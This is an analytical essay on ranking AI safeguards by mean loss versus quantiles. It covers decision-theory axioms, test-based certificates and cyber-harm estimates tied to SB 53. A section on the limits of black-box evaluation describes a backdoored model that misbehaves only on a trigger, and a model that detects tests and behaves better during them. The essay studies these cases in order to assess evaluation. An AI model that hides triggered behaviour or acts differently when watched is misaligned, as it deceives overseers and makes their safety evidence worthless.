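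To construct such a certificate, the analyst can imagine a $1 bet against each state. Each bet must pay no more than $1 on average if its state is true, so a large payout is evidence against that state. The analyst divides the loss in each state by the payout of the bet against it, and R is the largest result. For a bet against the catastrophic state, the payout can be the likelihood of B's score if B is good, divided by its likelihood if B is catastrophic. Reducing a $1 billion loss to $10 million requires a payout of at least 100, which corresponds to a score of about 3.08. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much, the payout must be at least 100,000 and the score about 5.0.

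| Possible loss from B | Score needed, P-certificate with alpha 5% | Score needed, E-certificate | Chance that a good B reaches the E-certificate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.645 | 3.08 | 70% |
| $1 trillion | 1.645 | 5.0 | 8% |

The E-certificate keeps the mean loss at or below $20 million in both rows. It works for losses without an upper limit, but the loss in each state must be finite. If B has an infinite mean loss in the catastrophic state and the company uses that mean as L, no finite R meets the requirement. The company can then adopt B only if its tests rule that state out with certainty.

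### What more tests of the same kind cannot show

With a large enough sample, the company could solve several of these problems. It could distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, and it could estimate a high quantile without assuming anything about the tail. Other problems would remain no matter how many tests it ran.

A test may show that an attacker could get attack code from the model, but not whether the code would take down one website or a payment network. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues that a clean record limits the risk only when combined with a model of how much harm failures cause. After 3,000 clean tests, the company can put an upper bound of one in a thousand on the failure rate. Expected harm per use is then at most one thousandth of the mean harm per failure. If that mean is infinite, so is the bound, even after 3 billion clean tests.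 Estimates of severity have to come from incident records, insurance claims or studies of the systems that an attack could damage.

People may also use a model differently after release. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers an unsafe model that behaves exactly like a safe one except when an input contains a trigger. The paper proves that when the tests will probably miss the trigger, every method of estimating deployment risk has a substantial average error for at least one of the two models. If the trigger appears in one test input in a million, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it. If the trigger depends on a new product or an event after the release date, and so never appears in the test inputs, running more tests will not reveal it.

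Attackers make this worse because they don't pick their queries at random. A query that accounts for one in a hundred million ordinary queries hardly affects the average failure rate, but it may become common once an attacker finds and shares it. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and they point out that deliberately searching for failures can mislead, because a search may find failures too rare ever to matter or miss serious ones elsewhere.

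A skilled search can still provide far more evidence than extra random prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of a testing campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. In a benchmark where the failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to raise the odds of the lower rate as much. A campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

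Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. The tests are then no longer independent draws from the model's ordinary behavior, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply. If a model detects 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, only about 30 of 3,000 clean tests provide evidence about real use. The upper bound on its failure rate is then about 10% instead of 0.1%, and the company usually can't reliably tell what share of its tests the model detected.

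## Reasons for and against ranking by the mean

A company that knew every probability exactly would still have to decide how to rank the safeguards' loss distributions. Defenders of the mean appeal to axioms about consistent choice. They also argue that a company averse to catastrophe should assign catastrophes larger losses rather than abandon the mean, and that results average out over many decisions.

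### The axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered someone who ranks lotteries, meaning options with a known probability for each outcome. They assumed, in effect, four things:

- For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.
- In that case, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
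- If A is better than B, a 30% chance of A is better than a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same thing either way, and likewise for any other percentage (independence).

To see how an average follows, suppose losses range from $10 million to $9,010 million. By continuity, a sure loss of $30 million is as bad as a gamble with some chance of losing $9,010 million and the remaining chance of losing $10 million. The chance of losing $9,010 million in that gamble is the score of a $30 million loss, and every other loss is scored the same way. By independence, the company can replace each loss in a lottery with its equivalent chance of the worst outcome. The lottery then reduces to a single chance of the worst outcome, which is the average of the scores, so the better lottery is the one with the lower average.

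Savage derived the probabilities as well, from choices among actions whose outcomes depend on an unknown state. His counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle, which says that if two actions have the same outcome in some states, the choice between them should not depend on what that outcome is.

Many people break this principle. In a version of Maurice Allais's experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most (82%) took the certain $2,400. The same people also chose between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400, and 83% took the 33% chance, so at least 65% made both choices. But the second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so nobody who follows the axioms can make both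 choices.

Savage made the same choices when Allais first asked him, and later decided they were a mistake. The best reason to agree with him is that people who violate independence may be unable to keep to their own plans. Ranking by a quantile violates independence. Suppose a company ranks its options by the 99% quantile of loss. Whatever the company does, there is a 0.5% chance that thieves will steal a copy of its model and cause a $1 billion disaster. If there is no theft, the company's own deployment has a 0.8% chance of causing a disaster of the same size, unless the company pays $1 million for monitoring.

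Before the company knows whether there was a theft, ranking by the 99% quantile favors monitoring. Without monitoring, the total chance of disaster is about 1.3%, so the quantile is $1 billion. With it, the chance is 0.5% and the quantile is $1 million. If the company then learns that there was no theft, the chance of disaster without monitoring is only 0.8%, so the quantile without it is zero and the ranking reverses. The company would buy monitoring in advance and then sell it back for a refund of $100,000, leaving it worse off than if it had never bought it. By the mean, monitoring is worth $8 million even if there was no theft, so the news doesn't change the decision.

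The company can avoid this loss by committing to the original plan, as it already does when it fixes a decision rule before testing. *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* gives axioms for the period-by-period method used in the saving model mentioned earlier. With that method, the company would never buy the monitoring and would accept a 1.3% chance of disaster, although it tolerates only 1%.

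### Aversion to catastrophe in the loss scale

The axioms support an average of scores, and the scores need not be proportional to dollars or deaths. Someone who wants a large disaster to count more than in proportion to its harm can give it a higher score, as the squared-loss penalty does. On this view, people who say the mean neglects catastrophes have used the wrong loss scale.

The objection is that somebody has to choose the scale, and that choice can determine the ranking. In *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, Buchholz and Schymura (2012) find that at plausible levels of risk aversion, a catastrophe of negligible probability can dominate the evaluation of a project. At low levels of risk aversion, the catastrophe's influence vanishes as its probability goes to zero. They consider both results ethically unacceptable. In an earlier version, Buchholz and Schymura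 (2010) add that most alternatives to expected utility aim to give catastrophes more attention, which could make the first problem worse.

A catastrophe may not have a price. *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans* (Hammond, 2015) builds on 1974 work by Michael Jones-Lee, who showed that there can be a critical probability of catastrophe beyond which no payment is enough compensation. Suppose a person's utility is 0 in a catastrophe and 0.9 today, and approaches 1 as income grows without limit. If the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 10%, no income in the other 90% of cases, however large, can bring the person's average utility back to 0.9.

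A defender of the mean can reply that the axioms require a score for a catastrophe, not a price, and that a company that refuses to choose a score still makes the judgement implicitly. When the filter is weak, a company that ranks by mean dollars should choose vetting if the terrible year costs more than $2.01 billion. A company that ranks by the 95% quantile chooses the filter, so it acts as if the terrible year cost less than that, although it never discussed the figure. This seems to me a good reply to anyone who claims to avoid pricing catastrophes, but it doesn't help a company find the right score.

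Economists usually require the scores to have an upper limit. Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, explains that this avoids the St. Petersburg paradox. With a limit, the average score is finite even when mean harm is infinite, but a very large disaster may have almost the same score as one ten times worse.

### Averaging out over many decisions

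A simpler argument for the mean is that, over thousands of decisions, a regulator's average loss per decision will be close to the mean. Choosing the safeguard with the lowest mean each time therefore gives the lowest total loss in the long run.

This argument requires the losses to be largely independent. Suppose 100 approved models share an undiscovered flaw, and there is a 0.9% chance that it causes a catastrophe in all of them and otherwise it causes none. The mean is 0.9 catastrophes, but the actual number will be 0 or 100. Approving more models with the same flaw does not bring the average loss per model closer to the mean. If heavy-tailed harms are independent and have a finite mean, the average does converge to it, but perhaps too slowly to help, because much of the mean comes from very rare events.

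A company may also not survive long enough for its results to average out. Suppose a company keeps releasing models, each with a 99% chance of raising the company's value by 2% and a 1% chance of destroying it. Each release raises the mean value by 0.98%, so after 500 releases the mean is about 131 times the starting value, but the chance that the company still exists is only 0.7%.

Defenders of the mean can drop this argument and still rank by the mean, because the axioms apply to a single choice and don't depend on repetition. They can also say that the company in this example averaged the wrong quantity. If it gave bankruptcy a bad enough score, it would stop releasing models long before the 500th. That is a fair answer, but the case for the mean then depends entirely on the axioms and the choice of scores.

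### Respecting dominance and nothing more

Manski rejects the idea that the axioms bind a decision maker. In *Actualist Rationality* (2011), he points out that they concern consistency across many hypothetical choices, while a decision maker wants to do well in the one choice she actually faces. He argues that any choice that respects dominance is rational for that purpose. Manski and Tetenov also note that later work in decision theory has made the axioms look less compelling.

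This protects the company from criticism based on choices it will never face. In the monitoring example, though, one company makes both choices within a year. A regulator also makes many decisions, and the people it protects bear the combined result.

Dominance also leaves many choices undecided. When the filter is weak, neither the filter nor vetting dominates, so Manski's position permits either, even though the filter's mean loss is more than three times that of vetting.

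A better mean can become much more decisive if the decision maker also counts harms from other sources. Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz proved in 2020 that if one option has a better mean than another, there is always some independent background risk that makes it dominant when added to both. Suppose a regulator cares about a country's total harm in a year, and the error in forecasting harm from everything else follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, with a standard deviation of $3 billion. Total harm is then less likely to exceed any given level with vetting than with the weak filter. Replacing the filter with vetting adds $20 million in 99% of years and removes $8,980 million in the other 1%. When the background is this spread out, the change in the chance of exceeding any level depends mostly on the average of these shifts.

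Every quantile of the country's total harm is therefore lower with vetting, although the 95% quantile of the harm from this one model is lower with the filter. The result depends on the shape of the background risk. A normal distribution wouldn't produce full dominance here, however large its standard deviation, because its tails are too thin. A company that counts only its own losses may also have too little background risk for this result to hold.

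### What singles out quantiles

Ranking by quantiles also has an axiomatic basis. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, noted that such a ranking stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of outcomes. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, proved a converse, that a measure must be a quantile if it changes in the same way as the outcomes under every such rescaling, respects stochastic dominance and satisfies a mild continuity condition.

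Ranking by the mean can depend on the scale used to measure harm. In dollars, the weak filter's mean loss is $100 million, which is worse than vetting's $30 million. If the company records harm on a logarithmic scale, the filter's mean corresponds to a loss of about $10.7 million, which is better than vetting's $30 million. The 95% quantile corresponds to $10 million for the filter and $30 million for vetting on either scale, so its ranking doesn't change.

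Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, show that the rescaling condition is enough by itself if it also covers continuous scales with flat stretches, where different losses get the same value. A simple example shows part of the reason. Suppose a loss is either 0 or 1, and the measure assigns it 0.3. Stretch the scale so that 0 and 1 stay where they are but 0.3 moves to 0.5. The loss never takes a value between 0 and 1, so it is unchanged and the measure must still be 0.3. But under the condition, the measure must move to 0.5. Only a measure of 0 or 1 avoids this contradiction.

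As the chance of the larger loss rises from zero to certainty, the measure must therefore jump from 0 to 1 at some point, lambda. Such jumps are unavoidable if we don't specify how much worse one harm is than another.

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, starts from choices among actions, as Savage did, and derives both the probabilities and the quantile level from five axioms. Three require that the person has a consistent ranking, isn't indifferent to everything and doesn't react abruptly when certain events become very slightly more likely. A fourth makes the derived probabilities add up. The central axiom, which replaces the sure-thing principle, is that each action has a pivotal event whose outcome determines how good the action is. Changing the other outcomes makes no difference as long as the better ones stay at least as good as the pivotal outcome and the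 worse ones at least as bad. Rostek describes this as picking a typical outcome and discarding the tails.

Ranking by a quantile suits problems in which people can order outcomes but can't measure the distances between them, such as career choices or school grades. A regulator might judge that a leak of medical records is worse than a day without service, and that a death is worse than either, without having a common unit for all three. A quantile also exists when the mean doesn't, and a few enormous values in the data hardly affect it.

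However, a regulator who ranks safeguards by a quantile can't take into account how much worse one outcome is than another. Suppose one safeguard has a 1.5% chance of a minor incident, and another has a 0.9% chance of a catastrophe. Both otherwise cause no harm. The 99% quantile is a minor incident for the first safeguard and no harm for the second, so the regulator must prefer the one that can cause a catastrophe. This is true even if a catastrophe is rated a million times worse than a minor incident, because the ranking depends only on the order of the outcomes. Rostek herself warns against using quantiles when the spread of outcomes is a concern, as it usually is with rare catastrophes.

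The regulator could reverse the ranking by choosing a lambda of 0.005, but that would leave out a catastrophe with a 0.4% chance. A lambda close to zero amounts to judging each option by its worst outcome, and Rostek remarks that people who did this wouldn't invest or drive. It is hard to justify any particular value in between. The mean also requires a number that looks arbitrary, the score of a catastrophe, but a small change in that score changes the mean only slightly.

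One proposal is to let the tolerated probability depend on the size of the loss. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) studies measures of this kind. They have a property called locality, which means that a measure's value doesn't change when probability is moved only among losses above that value. So the value can still be unaffected by how large the worst losses are.

### Ignoring small probabilities

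In a similar debate in philosophy, Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he says, they may repeatedly take long shots and very probably end up poor. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Monton calls this rule "Nicolausian discounting" after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 as a solution to the St. Petersburg paradox.

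The effect of ignoring improbable outcomes depends on what counts as one outcome. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between -1 and some large number. If the largest prize is $1,000, the player wins about $500 on average and can lose at most $1. But each outcome has a probability of only about 0.1%, so someone who ignores every outcome with a probability below 1% would ignore them all. For harms, one remedy is to rank the outcomes by severity and ignore the worst 1% as a group. The worst loss that remains is the 99% quantile.

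Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for ignoring small probabilities: the evidence for them is often poor. This is somewhat persuasive when somebody makes up a probability such as 1 in 10^20, but much less so for an AI system that has passed 300 tests. The system's failure rate could still be close to 1%, so the poor evidence is a reason to worry that the true probability is higher than estimated.

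The company in the monitoring example would have the same problem if it averaged its losses but ignored any chance of disaster below 1%, because it would count the 1.3% chance before the news and ignore the 0.8% chance afterwards. The philosopher Petra Kosonen considers this kind of exploitation a difficult challenge for people who discount small probabilities.

Counting every probability can also mean trading a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a much larger one. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) describe a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers him ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. The man dies after making 50,000 trades, which left him less than one chance in 10^21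 of living any longer.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. On a reckless theory, it is worth risking any certain gain for a tiny chance of a large enough one. On a timid theory, at some point no increase in the prize, however large, justifies a slightly lower chance of winning. On a theory that is neither reckless nor timid, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

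Ranking by the mean is reckless if harm has no upper limit, because it implies that people should accept any certain harm to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough one. *Tiny probabilities of great value* calls the corresponding view about benefits "fanaticism". Ranking by a quantile is extremely timid, because a tiny difference in probability can outweigh any difference in severity. For example, the 99% quantile ranks a 1.0005% chance of a broken window as worse than a 0.9995% chance of human extinction.

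Real harms have limits, which makes ranking by the mean easier to accept in this dilemma. If the worst outcome is the death of all 8 billion people now alive, and each death counts equally, ranking by the mean implies accepting one certain death to avoid any chance of that outcome greater than 1 in 8 billion. Some people will find this too strict. I find it much easier to defend than what ranking by a quantile implies about the window, although counting future generations would make the implications of using the mean far more extreme.

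### A hundred approvals

The chance of dying on any one car journey is tiny, so someone who ignored it would never wear a seatbelt. People who do wear one may be thinking of their overall risk from many journeys. A regulator who approves AI systems one at a time has a similar problem, because small risks from each approval can add up over many approvals.

Suppose 100 systems each have an independent 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each passes a test that tolerates a 1% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

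1 - 0.991^100, or about 60%

The 99% quantile of harm is zero for each system and four catastrophes for all 100 together.

One could reply that the tolerance should apply to the whole policy. To keep the total chance at 1%, the regulator could allow each of the 100 systems a chance of about 0.01%. But each developer would then need about 30,000 clean tests instead of about 300.

The regulator also has to know in advance how many systems will apply. If it approves the first one at 0.9%, only about 0.1 percentage points of the tolerance remain, and it may have to reject a later system that is safer and more useful. The regulator could reserve a share for each future applicant, but developers could then split one product into several to get more shares, or combine several products into one if it limited each application instead.

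It is also unclear whose risks to count when assessing a policy. Suppose all catastrophes are equally large and a regulator is considering a system with a 0.9% chance of causing one. If systems in other countries already carry a 2% chance, approval raises the total to about 2.9%. The 99% quantile of total harm is one catastrophe either way, so it gives the regulator no reason to refuse. If the other systems carry no risk, the quantile stays at zero and again gives no reason to refuse. But if they carry a 0.5% risk, approval pushes the total above 1% and raises the quantile from zero to one catastrophe, which is a reason to refuse. Beckstead and Thomas object to timid theories on similar grounds, because distant events that nobody can affect may change which action is best.

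The mean avoids these difficulties. Each approval adds 0.009 expected catastrophes, regardless of the other approvals. If a catastrophe costs $9 billion, the regulator can approve any system whose benefits exceed $81 million plus its other costs. This remains true if the failures are related, although the chance of at least one catastrophe could then be anywhere from 0.9% to 90%. But the mean is the same whether catastrophes are scattered or a hundred happen at once. If a society could recover from one but not from a hundred, the loss scale would need to reflect that difference. The total loss would then no longer be a simple sum, and the regulator would again have to consider the approvals together.

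### Axioms for catastrophic risk

Chichilnisky argues that expected utility itself gives too little weight to rare events, and replaces the usual axioms with three others. The ranking must be linear and continuous in utility, sensitive to low-probability events, and sensitive to high-probability events.

Her case against expected utility rests on a short proof. If utility is bounded and one option has higher expected utility than another, there is some probability small enough that changing either option's outcomes in a less likely event can't reverse the ranking. For example, if no loss can exceed $1 trillion, changing an option's losses in an event with a probability below 1 in 15,000 alters its mean loss by at most about $67 million, which isn't enough to reverse vetting's $70 million advantage over the weak filter.

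But "insensitive" seems too strong a word for what she proves, because the threshold depends on which options the company compares. If their mean losses differed by only $1 million, the threshold would be about 1 in a million. Expected utility therefore has no fixed probability below which a catastrophe stops affecting the ranking, whereas a 99% quantile can leave a catastrophe with a 0.9% chance out of every comparison. Her proof also fails if harm has no upper limit, because a large enough loss could then reverse the ranking at any probability.

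Chichilnisky shows that any ranking that satisfies her axioms has the form

theta × expected utility + (1 - theta) × a term for extreme states

where theta is between 0 and 1. In her simplest example, the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the extra term is the limit that utility approaches as the number grows. Changing the outcome in state 5, or in the first million states, has no effect on this term. A company with a finite list of possible catastrophes would therefore get no extra protection against any of them. Chichilnisky later extended the approach to finite lists in *Catastrophic Risks with Finite or Infinite States*.

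The extra term is a purely finitely additive measure. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Chichilnisky's measure gives zero weight to each numbered state but positive weight to all of them together. Hammond regards the loss of countable additivity as the drawback of her approach. *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects* (Lauwers, 2010) proves that nobody can show such measures exist without the axiom of choice, a principle that lets mathematicians assert that an object exists without describing it. The term is easy to calculate when utility approaches a limit, but no explicit formula covers every case.

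Hammond sketches an alternative that keeps countable additivity and gives the rarest events infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The decision maker compares ordinary expected utilities first and uses the infinitesimal probabilities only to break ties. This approach would give no extra weight to a one-in-a-million catastrophe, because one in a million is an ordinary probability.

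Chichilnisky's practical example is an electricity company that wants to supply as much power as possible on average while keeping the probability of a blackout low. She says such a criterion would satisfy her axioms. But if the company maximizes average supply minus a fixed penalty times the probability of a blackout, it is maximizing an ordinary expected utility in which each blackout carries that penalty. Her own proof implies that this criterion is insensitive to rare events whenever supply is bounded.

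## Expected harm in proposals for AI release decisions

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed judging the release of an AI model by the expected harm it would add in a year, summed over all attacks. They build on two earlier papers, neither of which relies on the mean alone.

### From risk limits to expected harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit. A compute threshold depends on the amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold depends on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. It can be a single expected value or a set of limits, such as one for accidents that kill ten people and a stricter one for accidents that kill a thousand. For deaths, regulators seem to use sets of limits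 much more often than a single expected value, as Dutch regulators do for hazardous plants. The paper presents an expected value as only one option, although Anterola and colleagues cite it as recommending expected harm.

Koessler and colleagues also advise against basing a release decision on a risk estimate alone. Such estimates are still unreliable for AI, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

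*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how to produce the estimates. Analysts pick attack scenarios, break each into steps and estimate the risk without AI. Experts then judge how much a model with a given benchmark score would raise each number, and a simulation combines their answers. The output is a statement such as "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages".

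This probability reflects only the experts' uncertainty about the parameters, so it is not an exceedance probability for actual harm, which also depends on chance events after release. The simulation draws a value for each uncertain parameter and then calculates the result. Suppose the experts know that there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. Expected damage is then $1 billion a year in every run, and the simulation would give a zero probability of more than $2 billion, although actual damage has a 1% chance of reaching $100 billion.

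Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates capture only uncertainty around the mean and so probably understate the risk when tails are heavy. They recommend modeling tail risks separately. They also fit the experts' damage estimates with a distribution that has a maximum value, which rules out an unlimited power-law tail.

### A threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues apply this approach to ten kinds of cyberattack, from password theft to attacks on critical infrastructure. For each kind, they multiply the number of attempts that AI adds in a year by the chance of success and the average harm per success.

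They start from a world without AI, in which cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year. That figure comes from a 2026 study that combined surveys of British businesses and of individual Americans with data on security spending. Its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, which is a lower bound.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of harm per success. A capable model available to the public adds 10% more attempts, 60% of which succeed, so the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion. They then multiply by an exposure factor for each way of releasing the model.

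| Who can use the model | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year | If the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 200% | $135.8 billion | $27 billion to $272 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | 100% | $67.9 billion | $14 billion to $136 billion |
| The public, with stronger filters | 45% to 60% | $39.3 billion | $8 billion to $79 billion |
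| Vetted customers | 0.1% to 9% | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with a reference level of $1 billion a year. The total for public access is $67.9 billion, so a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its public-access level to get below the reference. The total for vetted access is below $1 billion, but it would exceed that level if exposure were slightly more than three times what they assumed. They conclude that only internal use clearly falls below the reference.

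They call all their inputs "author-calibrated priors for illustration". They chose the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion, and no measurements support the exposure factors. Their two estimates of one important input, the chance that an attack on a large company succeeds, differ by a factor of seven. A simulated attack gave 60%, while multiplying the chances of the separate steps gave 8.4%.

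The result for public access is more robust than this suggests, because it would change only if the estimate were about 68 times too high. Anterola and colleagues also tested the effect of one large omission, the use of AI for defense. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from the simpler attacks, public access would still add $30.7 billion in harm a year.

### A yearly mean and a single incident

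The $1 billion reference comes from California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). As Mayer Brown (2025) summarizes it, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute either to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. In both cases the harm must arise from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their own figure is a yearly total over many incidents, and say they use the $1 billion only as an order of magnitude.

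A model that leads to 10,000 incidents of $100,000 every year has an expected annual harm of $1 billion. So does a model with a 1% chance each year of causing a single $100 billion incident, but the difference between the two matters a great deal.

| | 10,000 small incidents | 1% chance of one huge incident |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance of a single incident above $1 billion | 0 | 1% |
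| Chance that the year's harm exceeds $0.5 billion | 100% | 1% |
| 95% quantile of the year's harm | $1 billion | 0 |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of years | $1 billion | $20 billion |

The two models have the same mean harm, but the second has a lower 95% quantile and the first has a lower tail average. Only the second could cause a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. A limit of $1 billion on mean yearly harm is therefore stricter than a limit on single incidents in some cases and looser in others. It would reject a model that causes $2 billion a year of petty fraud and accept one with a 0.5% chance of a $100 billion disaster.

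Anterola and colleagues chose inputs that resemble the first model. The table shows how many successful attacks AI adds under public access, using Anterola and colleagues' average harm for each kind of attack.

| Average harm of at least | Added successes per year | Share of the added harm |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.4 million | 100% |
| $250,000 | 79,500 | 61% |
| $4 million | 4,500 | 27% |
| $50 million | 1.6 | 0.4% |
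| $3 billion | 0.0026 | 0.01% |

On these numbers, AI adds one incident of $3 billion or more about every 380 years. Leaving such incidents out of the calculation would not visibly change the $67.9 billion.

But the calculation assumes that all attacks of one kind cause the same harm, when real attacks vary. Suppose the harm from attacks on large companies follows a Pareto law with the same $4 million mean. With a tail index of 1.5, the 4,500 added successes would include an incident above $1 billion about once every five years. With an index of 1.1, there would be about three such incidents every four years. The mean total harm is $67.9 billion in both cases, so nobody could tell from it whether catastrophes in the sense of SB 53 happen almost every year or once in centuries.

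More capable models could also change the tail without changing the mean much. Anterola and colleagues took their 60% success rate from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had failed all ten of its attempts. Even if a later model always succeeded, the total would rise only from $67.9 billion to $79.9 billion.

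The assumptions about the most skilled attacks matter more. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI mainly draws newcomers into attacks on critical infrastructure and that they succeed only 0.1% to 0.2% of the time, compared with 10% for existing attackers. If the newcomers succeeded as often as existing attackers, incidents of $3 billion or more would become about 55 times as frequent, at one every seven years, but the mean would rise by less than 1%.

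Safeguards can have the same uneven effect. Vetting keeps out amateurs more easily than it does spies, who can pose as legitimate customers, and the exposure factors reflect this. Moving from public to vetted access lowers mean harm by 99.5% but the frequency of incidents of $3 billion or more by only 91%. In an extreme case, if vetting stopped every ordinary criminal but admitted every attacker in the four most skilled categories, the remaining harm would average $0.25 billion a year, well below the $1 billion reference.

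### The case for bounding the worst case

In the same month, Navaie argued that research on AI alignment should bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes instead of reporting average performance. He writes that when losses have a long tail, "mean performance is not a summary of the object of interest". Nuclear regulators, for example, require several independent layers of protection and an explicit analysis of the remaining uncertainty.

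The cyber calculation supports part of this argument. The worst attacks make up a hundredth of a percent of its mean, so a reader worried about them learns almost nothing from the total. But their share is that small because of the probabilities and fixed severities used as inputs. A worst-case analysis with the same inputs would be just as reassuring about the chance of a $3 billion incident.

Navaie's principle also doesn't determine which of two safeguards to choose. Both the filter and vetting may allow some conceivable catastrophe, so a company that compared only the worst conceivable outcomes could find no difference between them. He declines to set a numerical target like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, because alignment lacks the accident data and well-defined failures needed to set one. He instead proposes a rule that the more severe and irreversible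 a possible failure is, the stronger the evidence for a safety claim has to be. A company could apply this rule with any of the criteria, for instance by requiring a smaller error probability before it adopts a safeguard that might fail disastrously.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues give no figure for mean harm. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of their frequency, success rate or death toll against experience. They sketch a future trigger based on a quantile. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The trigger would apply if, for example, the overall chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated results.

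That percentile describes the experts' uncertainty, so it doesn't measure how many people might die. A doubling is also ambiguous, because it could mean a rise from one in a million to two in a million or from 1% to 2%. Koessler and colleagues warn against relative measures for this reason. They compare heart attacks with shark attacks: if each killed 5% more people, nearly all the extra deaths would come from heart attacks.

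### What developers and laws limit

Few developers commit to any of these measures. The table lists the main triggers that Anterola and colleagues found in the policies of three leading companies in mid-2026.

| Company and risk | Trigger | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Mean, without a number |
| OpenAI, cyber, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale | Capability |
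| OpenAI, cyber, "Critical" | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | Capability |
| Anthropic, cyber | None | None |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Capability |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a mean criterion, but "severe" could describe the average harm or the size of the attacks. In its policy, Anthropic also asks for an argument that there is "no significant increase in likelihood" of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. This resembles a limit on the probability of a large harm, but it sets neither a maximum probability nor a minimum size of harm.

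OpenAI's capability triggers are easier to test. In April 2026 the company rated its GPT-5.5 model "High" for cyber risk after evaluating it, and introduced extra safeguards. Such a rating measures what a model can do, but not how often people would use it for an attack or how much damage would follow. All three companies also have triggers for AI that speeds up AI research, which refer to the rate of progress rather than harm.

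AI companies' safety policies are often vague about how much risk is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies against practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Companies also lack an outside standard to use instead, since nobody has published a single authoritative set of thresholds, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

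SB 53 specifies the level of harm x that counts as a catastrophe but not the tolerated probability p, so it supplies only half of an exceedance limit. Its phrase "foreseeable and material" could cover a 1% chance or a 0.001% chance. The law also leaves developers to write their own safety policies, and Anterola and colleagues note that it penalizes a company for breaking its own policy but not for missing a common standard. Under such a law, a company with vague thresholds takes on less legal risk than one with precise thresholds.

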